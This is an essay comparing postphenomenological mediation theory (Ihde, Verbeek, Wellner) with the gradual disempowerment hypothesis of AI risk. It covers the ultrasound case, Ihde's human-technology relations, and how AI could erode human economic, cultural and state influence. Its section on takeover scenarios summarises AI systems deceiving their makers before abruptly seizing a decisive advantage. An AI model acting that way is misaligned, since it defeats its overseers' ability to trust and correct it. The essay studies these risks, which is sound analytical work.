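# Mediation Theory and Gradual Disempowerment: Do They Share a Picture of AI Risk?

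## The two accounts and the question between them

Mediation theory is an approach in the philosophy of technology. Its proponents hold that people and technologies shape each other, and that a tool changes who its user is by changing what they can do, notice and care about. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents hold that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, cultures and states through the ordinary adoption of AI, in a series of decisions that each look sensible, without any machine trying to seize power. Neither account describes technology as an outside attacker, which raises the question of whether they share a picture of what AI might do to people.

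### Mediation theory

The American philosopher Don Ihde founded postphenomenology, the school to which mediation theory belongs. Phenomenologists since Edmund Husserl had studied consciousness as something always directed at an object. According to *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), Ihde turned this into a way of studying actual devices by asking what a person perceives when a thermometer or a dashboard stands between them and the thing they want to know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* lists his books of 1979 and 1993 as notable examples of the field's shift from a broadly hostile view of technology towards a more neutral one.

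Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, extended Ihde's work from perception to action and morality. His central claim is that a technology helps to constitute both the person and the world it connects. An ultrasound scan, for instance, helps to determine what an unborn child is for its parents and what the parents are in relation to the child. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) offers designers ways to anticipate such effects, assess them and build them in deliberately. Verbeek rejects what he calls the "opposition model", in which humanity and technology are two sides in a struggle. He wants ethicists to accompany a technology from within its development and use since, in his view, nobody can judge technology from outside it.

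The examples in that chapter include turnstiles, speed bumps and cell phones, but postphenomenologists have since moved on to AI. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a study of autobiographies generated by language models, describes a growing body of work on how algorithmic systems shape experience, interpretation and moral orientation. It also reports a long-standing complaint that the school has a "political deficit" because it is good at analyzing one person with one device but weak on institutions and history. This complaint matters a good deal when comparing the school with a theory about economies and states.

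### Catastrophe, with and without a takeover

Most writing on how AI could end or ruin human civilisation has described takeover scenarios, in which AI systems seize control fairly suddenly. In the usual version, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a system whose aims differ from those of its makers acts abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, possibly after deceiving them for a time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the main works of this kind, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025.

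The popular image of AI risk is the paper clip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses everything within reach, including people, to make them. Fortune (2023) mentioned it in early July. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not describe how AI could cause extinction.

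An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This definition is also open, since it doesn't require the catastrophe to be fast or to involve an enemy. Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks, which Kulveit and colleagues quote among their predecessors, already included a slow case, in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values.

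The demanding word in the definition is "permanent". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two quantities that are easy to run together. One is $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, a number from 0 to 1 for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. The other concerns the future. Let $E_{\text{agency}}$ be the permanent loss of meaningful human agency, and let $F$ be the hazardous process under way, which may be nothing more dramatic than gradual institutional change. Then

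$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^c \mid F), \qquad P(E_{\text{agency}} \mid F) = 1 - Q_{\text{agency}},$$

so $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the chance that people keep their agency or get it back.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose machines make nearly all important decisions for ten years, but people could take the decisions back whenever they chose. Influence in use is low ($H = 0.1$), but the prospects are good ($Q = 0.95$). Now suppose people still run most things ($H = 0.7$), but the skills, offices and votes they would need to reverse course are disappearing, and $Q$ has dropped to 0.4. The second world is in much worse trouble, even though people in it currently have more influence. On this account, a machine taking over a person's job is existential only if the means of revision are permanently lost.

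Kulveit and colleagues think that ordinary adoption could bring about that loss. They released their paper in January 2025 and put the case to the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (2025), so their readers include people who build AI systems as well as those who might regulate them. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because these systems needed human labour and thought, and that AI could remove that need.

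In most AI research, "alignment" is a property of an AI system, and an aligned system does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to societal systems. An economy is aligned, in their sense, to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They add that they are not calling such an economy just. A market that reliably supplies coffee to those who can pay for it counts as fairly well aligned with its customers, even if the plantation workers are badly paid.

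One kind of alignment does not guarantee the other. If every hiring, trading and purchasing program does precisely what its owner asks, each AI system is aligned, but the economy they jointly run may still direct less and less of its output to anything people need, because fewer and fewer of the buyers and sellers are people. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without the failure to align AI systems that begins a takeover. For this reason, *Gradual Disempowerment* says that current methods of aligning individual systems are not enough.

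### The supposed gap

The takeover scenario and Verbeek's chapter seem to exclude each other. Verbeek asks his readers to give up the ambition to "protect" humanity against "technological invasions", and a takeover would be close to a literal invasion. Mediation theory doesn't rule out hostile machines, but a mediation theorist can still think them a poor guide to what technologies do to people. Someone who worries about takeover will reply that we can't learn much about machines that can plan from speed bumps and ultrasound.

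Gradual disempowerment appears to avoid this quarrel because it involves no invader. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process needs no scheme or power grab by AI systems, and that individuals and institutions following their own local incentives are enough. A firm adopts AI because its competitors have, a ministry because a rival state has, and a lonely person because a chatbot offers patient company at any hour. The paper even uses Verbeek's vocabulary in places. Kulveit and colleagues write that earlier technologies, such as the printing press, "mediated" human participation in culture, but they use the word to contrast those technologies with AI, which they think could replace the human participants.

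The two accounts also fit together less neatly than they seem to. People and technology can end up on opposite sides even when the technology is not an invader, just as a village below sea level builds a dyke against a sea that has no hostile intent. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar kind of defence when they call for economists to track AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and for regulators to keep AI from gaining too much influence. These proposals treat humans and machines as separate sides, and Verbeek objected to that separation at least as much as to any hostility between them.

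### What "the same picture" could mean

"The same picture of AI risk" covers at least three claims, and each could be true while the others are false, so asking in general whether the theories agree is not much use.

One claim is that the two theories share a mechanism, meaning that they attribute change to the same causes working in the same order. It isn't enough that neither involves violence. If they share a mechanism, they should also predict the same result when a cause is removed, and there is already reason to doubt that they do. Without competition between firms and between states, much of the pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would disappear. But an ultrasound scanner would still change what parents see, even in a hospital with no competitors.

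The two theories might also share a view of what humans and technologies are. This question is central for mediation theorists. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* presents the claim that technological mediation co-constitutes people and their world as a commitment of the whole school. Kulveit and colleagues offer no theory of human nature, so their view has to be inferred from how they argue. They tally humans and AI separately, which suggests that they take the two to be separable parties.

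*Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* finds a tension within mediation theory. In the general framework, humans and technologies constitute each other, but some analyses of particular cases, including Verbeek's, seem to assume something exclusively human that technology mediates only afterwards. If that criticism is right, the two literatures may be closer on this point than mediation theorists would like.

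The remaining claim, about value, is that the same outcomes are bad according to both theories. This claim is the easiest to slip in without argument, because people who agree about how something will happen tend to assume they also agree about whether it is bad.

Two theorists may agree on how AI changes a society and still disagree about whether the result is bad. Suppose AI does almost all the paid work in a country, and a generous basic income keeps everyone comfortable. Citizens vote, but the economy no longer depends on them and hardly responds to them. A theorist who holds that what matters is how well people's lives go finds nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an economy much like this one, call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people can no longer direct resources towards ends they have chosen. The two sides might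 agree on every step that led there, and no further fact about how AI spreads would settle their dispute.

People who take the mechanism seriously disagree about this. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, considers accepting a future that humans do not control and trying to make it good for them anyway, which it describes as very hard but not a contradiction in terms. It is not obvious which side Verbeek would take. He insists that some relations between people and technologies are better than others and that rejecting a technology remains possible, and he thinks ethics should aim to improve the quality of lives "as lived with technology". Whether a comfortable life without influence meets that aim depends on what "quality" includes.

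People can also agree on how bad an outcome would be while disagreeing about how it would happen. Those who fear an AI takeover and those who fear gradual disempowerment give very different accounts of how humans would lose control, but they largely agree that losing it permanently would be a catastrophe.

### Who has made the comparison

Web and preprint searches found no author who connects mediation theory to gradual disempowerment, though a specialist journal or forum may contain such work. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Ihde, Verbeek, or Bruno Latour, the French sociologist whose work on humans and artefacts Verbeek draws on. Any apparent agreement or conflict between the two theories is therefore inferred from comparing their texts, and neither Verbeek nor Kulveit has endorsed these inferences.

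The silence is not very surprising. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Computer scientists and some analytic philosophers dominated the sample. The papers mostly conceived of AI as human-like, and few looked at how it is embedded in society. The reviewers note that critical voices seem to publish outside the two databases they used, so the finding reflects where people publish as well as what they think.

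Sceptics have not filled this gap either. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) say that scepticism has had little rigorous academic treatment, and they reconstruct three arguments: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They do not include Verbeek's objection that it is a mistake to picture humanity on one side and technology on the other. The philosopher Eisikovits came nearer to it in a popular article, *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), when he called the risk "more philosophical than apocalyptic". But he rejected both the idea of AI as an invader and the prospect of catastrophe, while gradual disempowerment is interesting because it rejects only the first.

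The closest scholarly work is the paper by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He faults Kulveit and colleagues, together with Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account of accumulating AI harms, for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social change. In their scenarios, he says, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without resisting. Historically, people have resisted, from the Luddites of 1811 to the screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. He wants scenarios that branch, in which institutions and organised groups "co-produce" the path a technology takes.

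*Gradual Disempowerment* can fairly be criticised for omitting organised resistance, but the charge of determinism is harder to sustain. It describes events as driven by competition among firms and states, which is a social cause, and it says outright that people can still intervene. Jedlička's argument is not mediation theory either, although "co-production" sounds like Verbeek's co-shaping. He cites neither Ihde nor Verbeek, and his main concern is what groups do to a technology when they fight over it. He also discusses children and adults who grow attached to machines, but he treats the attachment chiefly as a source of later political conflict. Verbeek, by contrast, claims that a technology has already partly shaped the people who resist or welcome it, including the standards by which they judge it.

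## How mediation theory says technology shapes people

Postphenomenologists use what Rosenberger (2024) calls a kind of toolkit, along with "anti-essentialist" commitments from American pragmatism. They doubt that all technologies share a single nature that is good or bad for humanity as a whole, so they think a thermometer and a chatbot need separate study. Their basic tool is Ihde's list of the ways a device can stand between a person and the world.

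### Relations between people, devices and the world

Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technology and wrote each as a short formula. An arrow runs from the person to whatever they are attending to, and brackets enclose things the person experiences as one. In an embodiment relation, such as wearing glasses, the person looks through the glasses, so the glasses share a bracket with the wearer. In a hermeneutic relation (from the Greek for interpreting), such as reading a thermometer, the person interprets the number as the temperature outside, so the thermometer shares a bracket with the world. In an alterity relation, a person deals with the device itself, a little as they would with another person. In a background relation, the device affects someone who isn't paying attention to it.

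Some newer technologies did not fit the list, so Verbeek (2015), in *Designing the Public Sphere*, added immersion, for surroundings that sense people and respond to them, and augmentation, for devices such as Google Glass that show the world and a layer of information about it at once. Verbeek had earlier added what is usually called the cyborg relation, for technologies that merge with the body so closely that nobody can in practice detach them, such as pacemakers and medications (Wellner, 2024, *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*).

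| Relation | Formula | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Glasses | A hearing aid with a trained model that picks out one voice in a crowd |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | A thermometer | An automatic translation of a foreign message |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | Operating a copying machine | A conversation with a chatbot |
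| Background | human (technology / world) | Air conditioning that switches itself on and off | A spam filter |
| Cyborg | (human / technology) → world | A pacemaker | A brain implant whose model decides when to stimulate |
| Immersion | human ↔ technology / world | A hospital bed that detects a fall | Street cameras that flag "suspicious" behaviour |
| Augmentation | (human – technology) → world, together with human → (technology – world) | Google Glass | Glasses that recognise a stranger and display their name |

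The position of the brackets affects whether a user can notice a fault. A scratched lens spoils the view at once. A wrong translation can read as smoothly as a correct one, and a person who doesn't know the language can't check it against the original. A spam filter's mistakes usually go unseen because few people check which messages it removed.

Wellner, a postphenomenologist who writes about regulation, thinks that AI changes the formulas. She replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", because an AI system has access to the world only as data. She also reverses the arrow to point at the person. Her formula for a border gate with face recognition is (I ← algorithm) → dataset. The algorithm acts on the traveller, who doesn't look at anything through the camera. It picks out her face, attaches a name to it, and keeps the gate shut if the match fails. The result goes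 back into the data to improve later matches.

Her formula for a news feed or a page of search results is I ← (algorithm – dataset). The user sees a list and can't tell how the ranking shaped it. She cites a 2019 experiment in which Ali and colleagues placed job ads on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. Ads for lumber jobs went mostly to men (over 90%) and to white users (over 70%), while ads for janitors went mostly to women (over 65%) and Black users (over 75%). Individual users could not have discovered this, because each saw only their own feed. Wellner calls such an arrangement "relegation", meaning that tasks are delegated to a machine in a way the user has not chosen and cannot resist.

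### Why mediation is more than influence

In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek says that subject and object "constitute each other", which is a stronger claim than saying that one influences the other. When people talk about influence, they usually assume that both things already existed in finished form. An advertiser, for example, influences a shopper who already has tastes, so it makes sense to ask what she would have bought without the advertisement. Verbeek's clearest example of mutual constitution is the radio telescope, which detects radiation that no eye can see. There is no unaided view for the astronomer's image to distort, and nobody could observe such radiation without the instrument. The telescope therefore helps to make both a new kind of object and a new kind of observer.

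As a rough test, a technology helped to constitute a person's decision if she would not have faced that decision without the technology. If she would still have faced it, the technology only influenced her.

Verbeek concludes, controversially, that moral intentions always belong to humans and technologies together. He is replying to another philosopher, Aaron Smith, who had argued that even complicated situations always have a human "prime mover", however hard to find, and that without one it becomes difficult to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. Smith would look for the manager who set the threshold, whereas Verbeek would attribute the intention to both the manager and the model. Verbeek's description may well be more accurate, since the manager never considered this applicant and the model has no policy of its own. But the applicant still would not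 know whom to complain to, which is the kind of problem Smith was worried about.

### The ultrasound case

Verbeek's main evidence for constitution is obstetric ultrasound. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered every pregnant couple two routine scans. At the first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, the clinic dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, usually with the help of a blood test. At the second, at twenty weeks, it checked the whole body for defects. Dutch law permits abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week, so a couple who received bad news at the second scan had about a month to decide whether to end the pregnancy.

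An ultrasound scan changes what the fetus is for its parents. At eleven weeks the fetus measures about 8.5 centimetres and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as large as a newborn. The image leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus seems separate from her, as though it had already been born. Later its sex becomes visible and the parents can name it. Verbeek says ultrasound thus presents the fetus as a person. It also presents the fetus as a patient, because the scanner's software measures its body and uses the measurements to estimate its risk of disease.

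The parents' position changes too. Health professionals now know things about the fetus that once only the mother could know. She becomes, in effect, the environment a vulnerable patient lives in, and other people may start to watch what she eats and drinks. Fathers tend to feel more involved, and employers more readily let them attend a scan than a midwife visit.

Above all, the scan turns the parents into decision-makers. Once it exists, declining it is also a decision, and one they may have to defend in a society where nearly everyone has it. Verbeek remarks that even a couple who want only to learn the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face.

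Verbeek argues that the scanner may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. Either way, it makes the pregnancy a matter of choice, and the first choice can lead to a harder one. The neck measurement gives only a probability. Certainty requires amniocentesis, a test on fluid drawn from the womb, which he says causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Most of the fetuses lost this way may have been healthy. A couple with no other reason to have the test must decide whether to take that risk only because of the scan. We also can't compare their decision about the result with what they would have decided without the scan, because they would have had no result to consider.

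The case persuasively shows two people acquiring a new role, with a responsibility they could not have had before. But it doesn't show that the technology created the people who took on that role. The couple already had a relationship, convictions and perhaps a disabled cousin, and these help to explain why they continue a pregnancy that another couple would end. Verbeek's conclusion that humans and technologies no longer have a "separate existence" is therefore stronger than his example supports.

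It is also hard to say how much of the change is due to the scanner. A routine offer, a legal time limit and a widespread belief that skipping the scan is irresponsible all help make the parents decision-makers, and a scanner in a country without these conditions would have a different effect. Verbeek includes this "specific organization" in his analysis, although critics charge that the school generally neglects politics. His evidence on outcomes is thinner. He cites a 2006 Dutch newspaper report for the claim that the twenty-week scan appears to have increased abortions for less severe defects, such as a harelip.

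The pattern could easily recur with AI. For example, software could estimate a teenager's risk of depression from her messages. Her parents may never have thought of her mood as something to measure. Once other parents have bought the software, not buying it becomes a choice her own parents have made about her, and they may blame themselves if she later falls ill.

### Force and visibility

Not every technology changes people this deeply. Verbeek offers a more practical classification for designers, who have to anticipate effects in detail. He had earlier distinguished coercive, persuasive and seductive technologies. The design researcher Nynke Tromp suggested sorting influences by how strong and how visible they are, which gives four types. In the grid below, the first example of each type comes from Verbeek's chapter and the second is a counterpart from AI.

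| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Coercive: a speed bump; a gate that opens only for faces it recognises | Decisive: a building with several floors and no lift; a hiring filter that discards applications before anyone reads them |
| **Weak** | Persuasive: a beep that reminds a driver to wear a seat belt; an assistant that suggests a reply to an email | Seductive: a coffee machine in the hall that gets colleagues talking; a video site that starts the next clip by itself |

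An influence can be hidden from one person and obvious to another. The employer who bought the hiring filter knows what it does, while a rejected applicant may not know that it exists. The force of an influence can also change over time. A driver can ignore a navigation app at first because she knows the roads. After ten years of following it, she may not know how to cross the city without it, and the same directions now have much more force. The grid describes an influence at a single moment, so a designer who consulted it only at launch would miss this change.

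The chapter also sorts influences by where they reach a person, using a scheme from Steven Dorrestijn, another philosopher of technology. Some act "to the hand", like a turnstile, and others "before the eye", like an energy meter. Influences "behind the back" work through the surroundings. For example, the spread of spectacles helped the printing press succeed, because much of the population could not have read without them. Dorrestijn's fourth category, "above the head", covers the influence of technology in general, and he places theories there that range from utopian optimism to dystopian pessimism. Verbeek leaves this category out because designers make particular technologies and nobody designs technology as such. That is sensible in a guide for designers, but it sets the general theories aside without refuting them.

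### The argument against opposition

Verbeek's case against the opposition model begins with the claim that humans and technology constitute each other. If neither can be understood without the other, there is no boundary between them, and an ethicist cannot stop harmful technologies from crossing it. He writes that being against technology is like being against gravity or language, which "simply form the basis of our existence".

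If no border separates people from technology, critics cannot judge it from outside. Verbeek draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that a critic can examine what has made us who we are without first escaping it. On this view, the most we can do is go to the limits of our situation and ask where a mediation comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. Verbeek thinks this is enough for serious criticism. He says that giving up the outside position only keeps people from overestimating how far they can distance themselves from technology.

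It is doubtful that mutual dependence between people and technology means there is no boundary between them. We can't understand a debtor without a creditor, and each makes the other what they are, but they are still two parties who can fight bitterly over what one owes the other. Verbeek would probably answer that technology goes deeper than a role like debtor, since it has shaped human beings for as long as they have existed. That may be true of technology as a whole, but it is much less plausible of any particular technology, especially one that arrived a few years ago.

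He does offer a different picture of struggle, taken from Martin Heidegger's essay on works of art. In Van Gogh's painting of peasant shoes, the shoes emerge from cloth and pigment, and it would be strange to say that the paint oppresses them. The example illustrates mutual shaping well, but paint and shoes don't compete for anything, whereas a translator and a translation program may be competing for the same fee.

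Gravity and language also differ in that people can change languages but not gravity. There is no point in approving or disapproving of gravity, though people can guard against its effects, as parents do with a gate at the top of the stairs. People sometimes change languages by force, as when schools in nineteenth-century Wales punished children for speaking Welsh. A person can object to that without opposing language itself or standing outside all language. The analogy shows that opposing language as such is futile, but it does not justify any particular thing that people do with or to a language.

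Languages can also die without force. Parents raise their children in the language that will get them work, each family has good reasons, and after a few generations nobody speaks the old one. The grandchildren may not feel they have lost anything, since they think and argue perfectly well in the new language. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar process. Someone can agree with everything Verbeek says about living inside language and still regard the death of a language as a grave loss.

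Verbeek accepts much of this. He grants that some relations with technology are better than others and that people can still reject a technology, and he denies that they are its powerless victims. Two years later he repeated that there can be grounds for rejection. At one point he states his main conclusion cautiously, saying that the opposition model "might not be the most productive" one for people who want to change a bad arrangement. That claim is about what works, so someone could accept it and still believe that a boundary exists.

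Given these concessions, he has no objection in principle to a demand like that of the March 2023 open letter. According to Fortune (2023), about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI systems, partly because such systems might lead to a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation. Many of the signatories had spent their careers building computers, and they opposed only one line of development for a limited time, so their demand is hardly comparable to opposing gravity.

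Even with these concessions, it is unclear how much rejection Verbeek would welcome. In the 2015 chapter he writes that "technological development will continue, and human existence will change with it", and that ethics should not focus on deciding which technologies to allow. Read strictly, this lets people reject a technology but discourages ethicists from spending much time on whether people should. He also doesn't say in either chapter how bad a relation must be before people should reject the technology. That question is especially difficult for him because he thinks technologies help shape the values people would use to answer it.

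### What mediation theorists have said about AI danger

A limited search found no statement by Verbeek on the 2023 open letters, human extinction or superintelligence. The closest is a lecture on ChatGPT he gave as rector of the University of Amsterdam. According to UvA Teaching & Learning Centre's *AI and education at the UvA*, he told the audience that "technology is not our opponent" and that AI connects people to the world. He suggested that people see AI as a competitor because it looks like an artificial agent taking over human tasks, and he compared their fears with Plato's fears about writing. He also warned against fatalism. He was discussing essays and exams, so it would be unfair to treat these remarks as his considered view of AI catastrophe.

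By January 2025 his tone was more wary. In *Wetenschap als verbinding*, a speech for the university's anniversary, Verbeek (2025) called AI a disruptive technology that increasingly forms the infrastructure of our thinking and therefore demands a critical attitude. He passed on advice that the university should avoid giving large technology companies still more influence over its work. Later, discussing the university's partnerships, for instance with the fossil fuel industry, he distinguished a "negative ethics", which keeps out what we do not want, from a "positive ethics", which creates the conditions for what we do want, and called them equally important. Applying this distinction to technologies as well would bring back some of the border guarding that his 2013 chapter discouraged.

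The claim that mediation theory rejects catastrophic views of AI is therefore an inference from the theory's general position. Verbeek's argument gives a reason not to picture AI as an invader from outside human life. But it contains no premise about what AI systems will be able to do or how firms and governments will use them, so it can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Other members of the school have written at length about AI but said little about catastrophe. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection “Postphenomenology in the Age of AI”*, introduces seven papers on subjects including collective memory, writing and the ChatGPT interface. In his summaries, none of them discusses extinction or a loss of human control. He believes that postphenomenology can give a balanced answer to whether AI is a threat or an opportunity, "without falling into extremes". Balance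 is a good habit in an inquirer, but an outcome is not improbable just because it is extreme. Mykhailov also admits that the school still lacks a systematic approach to AI, and that chatbots challenge Ihde's idea of alterity.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, explicitly attacks apocalyptic talk about AI. He is close to the mediation school but not really a member of it, though he too holds that technology shapes its users, even how they walk and move their fingers. He also sits on the panel of forty experts that advises the United Nations on AI. In a September 2026 interview, elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, he says that the idea of a moment when everything blows up and AI takes control is itself a problem, perhaps a bigger one than the software's present limitations. According to the headline, however, he also warns that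 the great majority will lose out unless we act now, and his panel's preliminary report, published in July, recognises a danger of losing control of the technology.

Of the mediation theorists, Wellner comes closest to taking the catastrophic view seriously. She cites a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the call for a pause, as a sign that even the possibility of a risk can take regulators by surprise, though she doesn't say whether she agrees with the letter. In a footnote she adds that AI, because it has a directedness of its own, "might be regarded as a risk in and of itself", and not only as something that connects people to risks elsewhere. She wants regulators to secure cooperation between humans and AI and to prevent "the domination of AI intentionality". AI can dominate people only if the two can sometimes be opposed. Wellner allows for that while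 keeping Ihde's relations and most of Verbeek's ethics, so a mediation theorist does not have to deny it.

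## How AI adoption could erode human influence

An ultrasound scan gives expectant parents a decision they did not have before, but it does not change how much their employers and their government need them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when AI removes that need.

### The argument in six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* builds its case from six claims. In outline:

1. Societal systems such as economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
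2. Two things keep them serving people. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and the systems need human labour and thought in order to function (implicit alignment).
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
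5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about implicit alignment. If governments listened to citizens only because citizens vote, a country could automate every job without its citizens losing political influence, since unemployed people have the same vote as employed people. The argument works only if a vote counts for more when the voters also do the work. Workers don't have to threaten anything to have this extra influence. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and literate even if it doesn't care about them, and a firm that treats its staff badly enough will have nobody to run the machines.

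This claim is hard to test because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* admits, no society has ever done without human labour. The nearest cases are countries that live on oil. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which collects predictions from researchers and company heads, cites Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's idea of an "intelligence curse", named after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to end up with governments that neglect their citizens. Two apparent counterexamples, Norway and pensioners, tell us little about a society that needs nobody's work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but its oil money arrived in a country that still ran on human labour. Pensioners do little paid work and politicians court them eagerly, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

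The premise that societal systems serve people fairly well is also open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. A sceptic could conclude that people have less to lose than the argument assumes. But the finding also suggests that votes alone don't make a government responsive, which would make anything else that does so more important.

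### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share, which measures what people earn, is about 60%. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses these figures to show how an economy comes to serve people. Firms pay wages, workers spend the wages on food, housing and holidays, and other firms make money by supplying those things, so no planner has to care about people's needs for them to be met.

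AI breaks this circle by reducing what companies pay in wages. If a haulage company replaces its dispatchers with software, their wages go instead to the company's owners and to the firms that run the software, and those firms spend much of the money on chips, electricity and data centres. One company doing this makes no difference, but if most companies do it, a growing part of the economy consists of firms selling to other firms, and a factory that makes cooling systems for data centres becomes a better investment than one that makes prams. GDP may rise quickly while this happens.

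Managers who regret this can do little about it alone. A company that keeps its human dispatchers has higher costs than competitors that use software, and loses business to them. Software is also much easier to supply, because a firm can add the equivalent of a thousand dispatchers in minutes by copying a program, while a person takes about twenty years to reach adulthood and some months to train.

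People may stop developing human skills even before AI has matched them. A student who expects software to read X-rays by the time she qualifies is unlikely to spend ten years becoming a radiologist. If enough students make this reasonable forecast, they help make it come true, because hospitals run short of radiologists and have to buy the software, even if it is worse than a good radiologist would have been.

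*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a reason why losing wages would matter more than losing other income. Each person has only one brain and can't acquire more, so as long as production needs brains, every working person owns a little of what it needs. Capital, by contrast, is mostly held by a small part of the population, and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated.

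### Culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture as something that evolves. A cultural variant, such as a song, a recipe or a religious rule, spreads when people copy it, and variants that badly harm the people who carry them tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have sex, grew to several thousand in nineteenth-century America and have since almost vanished. This check on harmful variants is loose, as the long histories of duelling and smoking show, but it has always existed because cultural variants have always needed people to spread them.

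AI systems could also become hosts for cultural variants. Unlike a printing press, a language model can write an article, summarise it and choose who sees the summary. A slogan could pass from one model's output into another's training data and keep spreading without any person believing it or gaining from it. A variant that seriously harmed people could then spread, because it would no longer depend on them to survive.

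AI systems that spread harmful ideas will probably lose customers if those customers can recognise the harm. Having money seems to give people less protection against harms they can't recognise. Rich people can already buy any advice they like, yet some still believe conspiracy theories or follow miracle diets. Customer pressure also depends on people keeping their money, an assumption that conflicts with the economic part of the argument.

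The argument about culture is still the most speculative part of the case. Economists can measure labour's share of income, but nobody has a comparable measure of how well a culture serves the people in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges in a footnote that culture forms many of the preferences people would use to judge this.

### The state

States have needed their citizens for revenue, armies and administration. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits will have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Its rulers may still want popularity, but they can govern with less of it.

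Soldiers provide a different kind of check because they can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, armed police and soldiers faced about 70,000 demonstrators against the East German government and did not fire. Any government that relies on human forces can't be sure they will obey an order to shoot at their neighbours. Autonomous weapons would reduce this uncertainty. Replacing officials with software would weaken a similar check, because a clerk ordered to remove thousands of names from the electoral roll can refuse, stall or ring a newspaper, while a program that works properly will carry out the order.

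The AI systems in these examples do not disobey anyone. An erratic system might even be safer for citizens than a perfectly obedient one, because the check on rulers was their subordinates' ability to refuse orders.

Elections would probably continue, but citizens' formal powers could stop giving them real influence without being abolished. The British monarch, similarly, still appoints the prime minister and assents to every law but does not run the country.

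### How a loss in one system weakens the rest

A society that lost influence over only one of these systems could use the others to regain it. Nineteenth-century factory workers were poor and had few political rights, but neither the factories nor the army could function without them. They could organise and strike, and many eventually won the vote, which they used to limit working hours and tax their employers.

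Suppose AI replaces most office workers and they demand a tax on AI profits. The AI firms supply most of the government's revenue, can threaten to move abroad, and can afford better lobbyists than people without wages can. Voters learn about the proposed tax from feeds and chatbots that run on the same firms' models. No one has to rig these to keep the tax out of view, since most people prefer other topics to tax policy. If people protest anyway, the police can monitor the organisers' messages in real time. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. The office workers therefore lose their economic power while their political and cultural means of regaining it also weaken.

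*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a related trap inside government. Agencies that keep responding to visible crises reassign their analysts to emergency work, and the economists who might have forecast slower dangers leave. Officials then rely on AI for judgements that they no longer have the staff to make or check. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years away to 25–35 years away, but do not prevent it. Those dates depend on equations that Sahoo chose, so the simulation shows that the scenario is internally consistent but not how likely it is.

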